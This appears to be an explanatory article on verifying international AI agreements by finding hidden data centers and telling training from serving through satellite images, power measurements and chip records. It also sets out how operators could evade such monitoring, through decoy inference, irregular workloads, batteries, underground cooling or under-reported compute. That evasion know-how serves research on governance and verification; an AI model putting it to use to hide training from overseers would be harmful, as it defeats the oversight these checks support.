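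A data center that generates its own power may hardly appear in the utility's records. Many operators now do this for ordinary commercial reasons, often because a grid connection takes too long. At Abilene, gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts supplement the grid, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. That is about 30 percent of the campus's estimated total power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. An investigator who checked only the Tennessee site or its grid connection would have missed them.

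But turbines provide other evidence. Their exhaust stacks are visible from above, they need fuel, and in the United States they need air quality permits. Cleanview and the Colossus investigators both used pictures and permits to track turbines that would not have appeared in a utility's record of electricity sales.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. They compared data centers of three sizes to learn how small one could be before outsiders could no longer find it. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

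| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common similar equipment is | Detection from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Found on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | Hard |
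| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have them | No distinctive exterior |

A 10,000-chip data center stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size. It fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a building that size rarely needs a row of cooling towers. A data center with a tenth of the computing capacity has chillers like those on many other buildings, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-metre container.

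The power column assumes about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips, but only about 4,800 with Horinger's. Outsiders can detect the heat, so the limit in megawatts is more reliable than the limit in chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt limit with a test of an image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that decides whether a satellite picture shows a data center. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. But the test included only four smaller data centers, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

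Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could recognise half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that gap. The two researchers acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

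The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, which are as much of a problem here as in the search for secret nuclear tests. If a country had a million buildings of roughly the right size and a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to check.

Others who work with these images set the practical limit higher. The Federation of American Scientists confined its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without the usual signs. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. The figures are compatible because it is easier for a program to recognise a 10-megawatt data center in a picture than for anyone to find the right picture. For outside researchers searching a whole country today,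 50 to 100 megawatts is probably the more realistic limit, although a government could spend much more on the search.

### Bitcoin mines, smelters and hospitals

A data center has to be told apart from other places that use a lot of power or cooling. Bitcoin mines are the most similar, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is well above the proposed detection limit. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, large hospitals and university campuses also have high, steady loads.

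Ordinary data centers add to the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an older estimate, made with 70 percent confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. It was probably too low even when it was made. Many of these data centers store files or run websites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 megawatts.

Combining two kinds of evidence removes many of these false matches. A smelter can use as much electricity as a data center, but it does not have rows of chillers around a plain, windowless building. A hospital may have similar chillers, but it also has an ambulance entrance and a sign. Bitcoin mines are harder to exclude. They can stop when the power fails, so they have less need for backup generators, and a site without them is more likely to be a mine. That clue is becoming less useful as the largest AI data centers also install less backup power.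 To be certain, investigators would need purchase records, information from people who know the site, or a look inside.

A government trying to hide a data center could weaken many of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much of the world's AI computing has been found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the world total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the total. On 3 December the share was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

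The other half may be unexamined rather than hidden. The researchers look for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. Coverage tripled in a year mainly because they examined more places, and it will probably keep rising. But the remaining sites are likely to be smaller on average, so each one will take more work and add less computing capacity to the total.

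Estimates for China are especially uncertain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published figures for the country's total data center capacity, including ordinary computing, differ by a factor of 15. They counted more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They work for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells this data, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

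Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Investigators can't tell from a company's name which building its chips are in, but they can ask the company.

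Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden data center. A million chips as fast as an H100 would nearly equal Colossus 2 in computing power, so the sales records alone do not rule out a very large hidden site. But a site that big would need about a gigawatt of power and cooling, and satellites would have a good chance of photographing it under construction.

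## How data-center signals compare with nuclear ones

Satellite pictures, permits and power lines can show outsiders where a large data center is and roughly how much computing it could do. But an agreement on AI would probably restrict how operators use the computers. For example, it might forbid training a model with more than a certain amount of computation but let companies keep serving their existing models to users. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to fit data, while serving, or inference, runs the finished model to answer requests. Both can take place on the same chips in the same building.

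The table compares the signals of a large AI data center with those of a nuclear test and a centrifuge plant.

| | Nuclear test | Centrifuge plant | Large AI data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the forbidden act | Fission products prove fission | Shows an ability to enrich, for fuel or for bombs | Power shows capacity, not use |
| Crosses borders unaided | Ground waves and sound do, and gas sometimes does | Almost nothing does | Almost nothing does, but satellites can photograph the site |
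| How long it lasts | Minutes for waves, weeks for xenon | Years | Years |
| Innocent sources | Many earthquakes and blasts, few sources of fresh fission products | Many buildings with similar power use | Ordinary data centers and bitcoin mines |
| Earliest warning | Usually after the explosion | During construction, if somebody knows where to look | Months or years before the first training run |
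| Threshold | Fixed by physics | Fell sharply when centrifuges replaced diffusion | May fall several-fold every year |

### Capacity and use

The explosion that violates a nuclear test ban also produces fission products, so finding them in the right proportions proves the violation. A data center emits nothing comparable. A site that draws 100 megawatts could be training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or mining bitcoin, and even a perfect measurement of its average power would not show which.

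Most nuclear signals are ambiguous too. Seismologists still can't tell whether the small event near Lop Nor in June 2020 was an explosion. But nuclear monitors may at least detect a second signal, such as xenon, that would settle the question.

Koopmanschap and Barten considered several other signals from data centers and found none that could serve the same purpose from far away. Chips that train a model together exchange data in a distinctive pattern, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The site's outside connection carries only occasional transfers, which an operator can disguise or do without. Cooling equipment makes noise and vibration, and computers give off radio waves, but investigators would need sensors close to the building, so they could use these signals to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country for hidden ones.

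An operator may also be able to hide the heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. By the formula for a reactor's cooling water, 10 megawatts would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second by only 0.024 degrees, while a gigawatt would warm it by 2.4 degrees. The method therefore suits small sites much better than large ones.

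Data centers have one clear advantage for monitors because, like plants that make bomb material, they stay in one place. If clouds hide one, a satellite can photograph it the following week.

### Telling training from serving

Rapid changes in a data center's power draw can reveal its workload, even though its average draw doesn't. Researchers have tried to read these changes at the chip and where electricity enters the site.

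In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model.

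They then disguised training in four ways, such as mixing it with decoy inference. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other disguises still detected at least 99 percent of the training. The disguise that was hardest to detect updated only a small set of added parameters between long stretches of inference, and the classifier detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

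A cheaper approach uses the chips' own sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. But the operator controls the software that reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay readings from permitted work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from a meter on the whole site's power supply. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating the cycle roughly once a second. Power falls by about 30 percent during each exchange. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

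The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting tone. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strong each frequency is in every frame, and looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

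V = (1/N) × (Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|)

N is the number of frames. Lⱼ is the logarithm of how far the chosen frequency stands out from the typical level in frame j, and kⱼ is the position of that frequency on a scale with steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. The first sum rewards a strong tone, and the second penalises jumps between frequencies. Random fluctuations can be strong in any one frame, but they rarely line up along a smooth path.

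In simulations, this method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody tried to hide, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, so hourly records from an electricity company would not show the rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings. For each one they calculated p, the chance that an honest site would score at least as high, and turned it into a weight:

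e = 1/(2√p)

The test multiplied the weights together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. For an honest site the average weight is at most 1, so if the recordings are independent, the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever getting that high. The smallest measurable p-value was 1 in 5,001, which gives a weight of about 35. Two such recordings in a row give a product of about 1,250, enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes.

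They also simulated eight ways of hiding training runs. The best one varied how much work the chips did between exchanges, and it escaped detection in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, monitors still caught 87 percent of these runs. In a small real experiment, this method needed 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model, though the increase could be different for a large model.

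The main weakness is that the power data were simulated, because companies don't share real measurements from large sites. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use that other computing jobs can have. An operator could hide the rhythm with batteries that charge during each exchange and discharge while the chips compute. Inspectors could respond by putting the meter between the batteries and the chips, but they would need access to the inside of the data center.

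### How much work a meter can miss

Inspectors might also want to know how much computing a site has done in total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a meter limits this only weakly. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the voltage and where the data are stored, and the operator controls all of these. A dishonest operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work:

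hidden operations ≤ ((r_max − r_min) × C + E) / r_hidden

C is the number of declared operations, and r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use. E allows for uncertainty about cooling and idle equipment, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could possibly use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

In calculations based on measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter could in the worst case miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41 percent. With the strictest additional checks, which include running the declared work again, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

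Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computing at a large site. The OpenAI campus at Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, which together peak at about 10²¹ operations per second. If the A100 result applied there, the operator could hide 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. That number is often discussed as a limit in AI rules. Hiding as many operations at a site with 10,000 H100s would take more than five years. Large declared sites therefore offer the most room to hide forbidden work, even though they are the easiest to find.

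### What the electricity grid reveals

All these methods need equipment at the site, but electricity companies can sometimes detect the rhythm of computing from the grid outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of records from Dominion, an American utility, contained power swings that repeated about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first suspected a grid stability problem and later traced the swings to computing work.

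Utilities already own instruments suitable for measuring power swings at data centers. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues found in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) that the standard sensors on transmission grids work well between 0.1 and 2 cycles per second, which covers the usual rhythm of AI training. The sensors are less reliable for faster swings. In October 2024, they showed the power draw of a Texas bitcoin mine swinging by 25 megawatts about 7.5 times a second, but a better recorder showed that it was actually swinging by 50 megawatts about 23 times a second.

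The mine is also an innocent source. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites an alert in which the North American grid reliability organisation named AI training and steel-melting electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such swings.

It is doubtful that a foreign government could use the effect. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated swings that spread across a large grid and found that bigger sites can make them stronger. In principle, a country might notice a large training run in a neighbour that shares its grid. But nobody has shown that this works, and the United States and China don't share a grid.

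Ordinary engineering rules may also remove the signal, even when no one is trying to hide it. The Texas grid operator has proposed that large sites should not repeatedly change their power by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. If all of Abilene's 824 megawatts of computing equipment trained one model, a 30 percent drop in power would be about 250 megawatts. To comply, the data center would have to smooth out about 96 percent of that swing.

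For now, monitors can distinguish training from serving only with equipment at the site or help from its electricity supplier. Nobody has demonstrated a method that works from another country.

### Warning before the act

The biggest advantage in detecting data centers, compared with nuclear tests, is that they can be spotted before they are used. In 1949, the United States got its first evidence of the Soviet bomb only after the explosion. A large data center takes months or years to build, mostly in the open. At Ajman, for example, the revised timetable allows more than two years for the first phase. A government that objected to a new site could raise the matter before anyone trained a model there.

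A training run that lasts several months also gives inspectors many chances to ask questions, and a government could stop it before it finishes.

But the early warning only covers capacity. Most agreements would probably still allow countries to build data centers, so governments would get many warnings about sites that are never used to break a rule. And a country that already has large data centers could begin a forbidden run without building anything.

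### A threshold that keeps falling

A one-kiloton nuclear explosion produces about as much xenon-133 today as it did in 1949, but the amount of computing needed for a given AI result falls as methods improve.

The time that a training run takes is:

time = operations / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. For 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips:

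time = 10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including the servers and cooling, the site would need 10 megawatts. Outsiders searching a whole country would probably miss a site that small. An operator in a hurry could use 100 megawatts and finish in a month, but one who wanted to hide would choose the smaller, slower site.

Training with more than 10²⁶ operations no longer seems a reasonable line between the most advanced AI models and the rest. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above that threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the state of the art.

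backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is possible, but a limit that most advanced models stay below would miss much of what it was meant to control.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about sixfold each year. The table applies this rate to several possible training limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to forbid training above three of these limits. The limit is 10²⁷ operations in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), and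 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025).

| Training limit (operations) | H100s for a 290-day run | Power now (megawatts) | Same result after one year | Same result after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
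| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Outsiders could probably find a 100-megawatt site, but they have little chance of finding one that draws 0.1 megawatts. Satellites therefore fall far short of being able to verify compliance with the strictest proposal.

The figures in the last two columns are based on the same chips, utilisation and length of run, so better chips would lower them further. They also depend on the sixfold gain continuing and on a secret project having the latest methods, although companies try to keep these to themselves. If the gain were only threefold a year, the 10-megawatt site would need 3.3 megawatts after one year and 1.1 after two.

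The figures also apply to reaching a fixed result. A state that wants to match the best current models may need more computing each year, because those models keep improving. Outside monitoring could therefore remain useful for longer against a rival trying to take the lead than against one trying to reproduce an existing model.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more ordinary sites. They could also limit something other than computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees advantages in this but notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. No one could check such a limit from a distance, because measuring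 loss requires access to the model.

### Diffusion plants and centrifuges

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI computing than a nuclear test is. The owner of an enrichment plant can use its capacity to make reactor fuel or material for bombs. Observers cannot tell which from the plant's electricity supply, just as they cannot tell from a data center's electricity supply what workload it is running.

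The smallest site that could produce a given AI result is also shrinking, as enrichment plants did when centrifuges replaced diffusion. If AI methods become six times more efficient each year, they would match a twentyfold efficiency gain from centrifuges in about 20 months. They may also keep improving after that, whereas the switch to centrifuges happened only once.

AI is harder to monitor than centrifuges in two ways. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel needs time to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and inspectors may notice the change. An operator can switch a data center from serving models to training them by starting a different program. A trained model is also easier to hide than enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because it is a file that people can copy.

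The supply of equipment is easier to monitor for AI than for nuclear programmes. Iran could get centrifuge parts from smugglers, but nobody can yet make advanced AI chips from smuggled parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all of these chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government can therefore watch a few factories instead of searching millions of buildings.

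### Where the proposals put physical detection

Most plans for verifying AI agreements use satellites and power measurements to support other methods. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods and classed remote sensing and energy monitoring among those that states can use without permission. They warned that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. At the time, the biggest models used around 10²⁵ operations.

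Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Ten 1-megawatt sites that worked together efficiently could do the job of a 10-megawatt site without any of them standing out. They also thought it would be difficult to recognise workloads from power use if a determined state tried to deceive inspectors. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but nobody has tested their methods against a state trying to do this.

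In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They expect the technical layers to be open to cheating until researchers have made much more progress, but they think states could start whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon.

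Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also combines many methods. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, it is one of six that include satellites, and it adds aerial surveillance, power monitoring, inspections, a chip register and whistleblower protection.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites would be the first part of such a system to fail as the limit falls, because each site gets smaller and more buildings resemble it. They think inspectors could keep control of known sites, since they could cut the power in the worst case. They also expect governments to be able to track new chips, or halt production if necessary.

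These views are more compatible than they may seem. Scher and Thiergart chose to track chips partly because they did not consider searching for buildings reliable. But tracking new chips does not find chips that companies bought before an agreement began, so someone would still have to look for those.

### What records, inspectors and insiders would have to supply

The 10,000 chips in the 290-day example, if each is as fast as an H100, are about 1 in 2,000 of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. To rule out a hidden site of that size, a register would have to account for 99.95 percent of all chips and give each chip's location as well as its owner. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 280 chips would be enough for the same work, or 1 in 73,000. So far, researchers have traced about 78 percent of the chips in the count to an owner.

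Governments would also need records of what known chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log details of each job, such as the kind of work, user, model and chip-hours. They argue that a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 percent. At Abilene, 6 percent is about 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing between uses, and says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside.

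Inspectors would have to confirm that the records are true. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Checking the computing itself is harder. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet.

Another option is to make forbidden training impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, while a chip that answers users sends out only a little text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but restrict those between groups. Each group could still run a model for users, but thousands of chips could no longer train one together efficiently. Inspectors would then have to check cables and network equipment, which is easier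 than interpreting a power trace.

Whistleblowers would have to supply the address of a site that is missing from the records, as an opposition group did for Natanz, or reveal that a registered site is doing forbidden work. Baker and colleagues say whether anyone does so depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A state might also stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person. But interviews only help if inspectors know whom to ask, which is harder with a small hidden site because it needs few staff.
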